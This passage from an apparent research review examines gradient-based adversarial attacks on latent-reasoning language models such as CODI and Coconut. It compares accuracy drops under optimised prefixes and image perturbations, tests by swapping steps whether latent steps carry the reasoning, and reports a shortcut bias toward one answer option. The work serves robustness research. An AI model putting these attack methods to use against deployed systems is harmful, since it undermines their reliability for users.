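A fairer comparison model for CODI already exists. Shen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 on the same problems to write out its equations, and it solved 61.6 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 55.6 per cent for CODI in their tests. Its chains average about 25 tokens, so sampling a fresh chain for each of 1,200 candidates would take about 30,000 tokens per problem. That is practical, and the attacker wouldn't need a recorded chain. If this model resisted attacks that succeeded against CODI, the latent steps would be a much more plausible cause of CODI's failures.

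One could also rerun the attack on CODI with the latent steps treated as constants during backpropagation. This would remove the chain term while leaving the model, its training and the scoring of candidates unchanged. Any drop in attack strength would show how much the chain term contributes. The drop might be small, because GCG can work with a poor shortlist.

Chen and colleagues' tests on images suggest that a written chain may not protect a model much. They used the gradient to raise the score of one chosen wrong answer at the last token of the question, before any reasoning began, and changed each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255. On one benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes out its chain, fell from 72.67 to 10.89 per cent. Three latent models built from it fell from around 70 per cent to between 1.78 and 3.78 per cent. The written-chain model did better than the latent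 ones, but it still lost most of its accuracy when the attacker could make many small changes to the image.

### How the damage reaches the answer

A latent model can go wrong because the prefix disturbs its intermediate steps or because the prefix affects the answer directly. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues exchanged the steps between the original and altered versions of each GSM8K problem. They included a small written-chain model, Qwen3-0.6B, for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

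| Model | Original problem, original steps | Original problem, altered steps | Altered problem, altered steps | Altered problem, original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.67 | 35.33 | 32.33 | 70.33 |
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 2.67 | 25.67 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67 | 10.67 | 0.67 | 23.67 |
| PCCoT | 48.33 | 25.00 | 0.33 | 30.33 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25.33 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

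The attack lowered Qwen3's accuracy almost entirely by changing its chain of thought, and restoring the original chain restored the accuracy. This is partly because a finished chain usually states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. A gradient computed along a recorded chain would therefore miss nearly all of the attack's effect. Writing out the steps also doesn't guarantee robustness, since Qwen3 lost more than half its accuracy.

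The latent models differ widely in how much the altered steps contributed to their errors. CoLaR's errors came almost entirely from those steps, as Qwen3's did. In RoT, the steps made hardly any difference, and the prefix affected the answer directly. CODI lies in between, since restoring its original steps recovered 23 of the 53 points it had lost. The extra gradient could therefore have helped the attacker a great deal against CoLaR, but probably not against RoT, which collapsed anyway.

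Chen and colleagues also measured how far the latent states moved, using cosine similarity. For CODI on GSM8K, the similarity between the states for the original and altered problems was 0.76 with optimised prefixes and 0.63 with the irrelevant facts. The states for two different problems had an average similarity of 0.28. The irrelevant facts moved the states further than the prefixes but did much less harm, so the size of the shift is a poor predictor of the damage. The damage presumably depends on whether the states move in a direction that affects the answer.

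### Whether the latent steps carry the reasoning

Like RoT, some other models seem to make little use of their latent steps. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters in two ways, once with Coconut's method and once to write out chains of reasoning. They then gave each model the intermediate steps it had produced for a different multiple-choice question. Accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points with written chains, but never by more than 3.4 points with latent steps, which changed only 8 to 23 per cent of the answers.

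Deliberately changing the steps gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues shifted the internal states in a direction meant to make replies sound happier. Applying the shift to the written chain of Llama 3 8B raised the share of replies with the intended tone from 26 to 100 per cent, while applying it to the latent steps raised the share only from 3 to 3.75 per cent. They conclude that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere.

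The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the models learned their latent steps on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, while the swapping test used general-knowledge questions. Steps learned on puzzles may not help answer a question about history. A written chain of reasoning taken from another question also tends to contain that question's answer, which the model may simply copy.

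Zhang and colleagues also tested for shortcuts by training a Coconut model on data in which about 75 per cent of the correct answers were option C. When this model was wrong, it picked C about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent after ordinary training. Without a comparison to a written-chain model trained on the same skewed data, we can't tell whether the latent steps contributed to this bias.

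Other researchers have reached similar conclusions on logic tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, find that Coconut and CODI often give the same answer without their latent tokens. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, used ProsQA, in which a model must follow a series of statements to decide which of two categories something belongs to. They edited one statement in each of 405 problems so that the other category became correct. On the problems each model had originally solved, a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning switched to the new answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for Coconut and 3.8 per cent for CODI, although Coconut had the highest accuracy on the unedited problems.

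Here the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not, which is the opposite of the failure that adversarial text exposes. A robustness test that only rewards unchanged answers would score such a model well for ignoring the problem.

Latent steps can matter more in arithmetic. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed them from trained GPT-2 models at test time. Coconut's accuracy barely changed on ProsQA, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on GSM8K. CODI's stayed at 80.0 per cent on ProsQA and fell from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent on GSM8K. One Coconut variant, trained with its stages partly shuffled, solved more GSM8K problems without the latent steps than with them, so even in arithmetic their role depends on training.

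The length of the task and the form of the answer also matter. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that CODI's latent states carry intermediate results it needs on short sequences of operations, but mostly show only the last intermediate result on a nine-step task. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of GSM8K. As training went on, replacing the latent states with noise changed more and more answers in the model that had to produce the number itself, and fewer and fewer in the model that only had to choose between two options.

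Whether a model uses its latent steps determines which part of the chain rule matters for a gradient attack. If the model ignores them, the sum over steps is close to zero and the attacker is in effect facing an ordinary classifier, whose gradient was always available. Success against such a model therefore doesn't show how useful a gradient through a chain is. Chen and colleagues' text experiments used arithmetic with open-ended answers, where latent steps are most likely to matter. Even there, the swaps showed that one model relied on them almost completely and another hardly used them.
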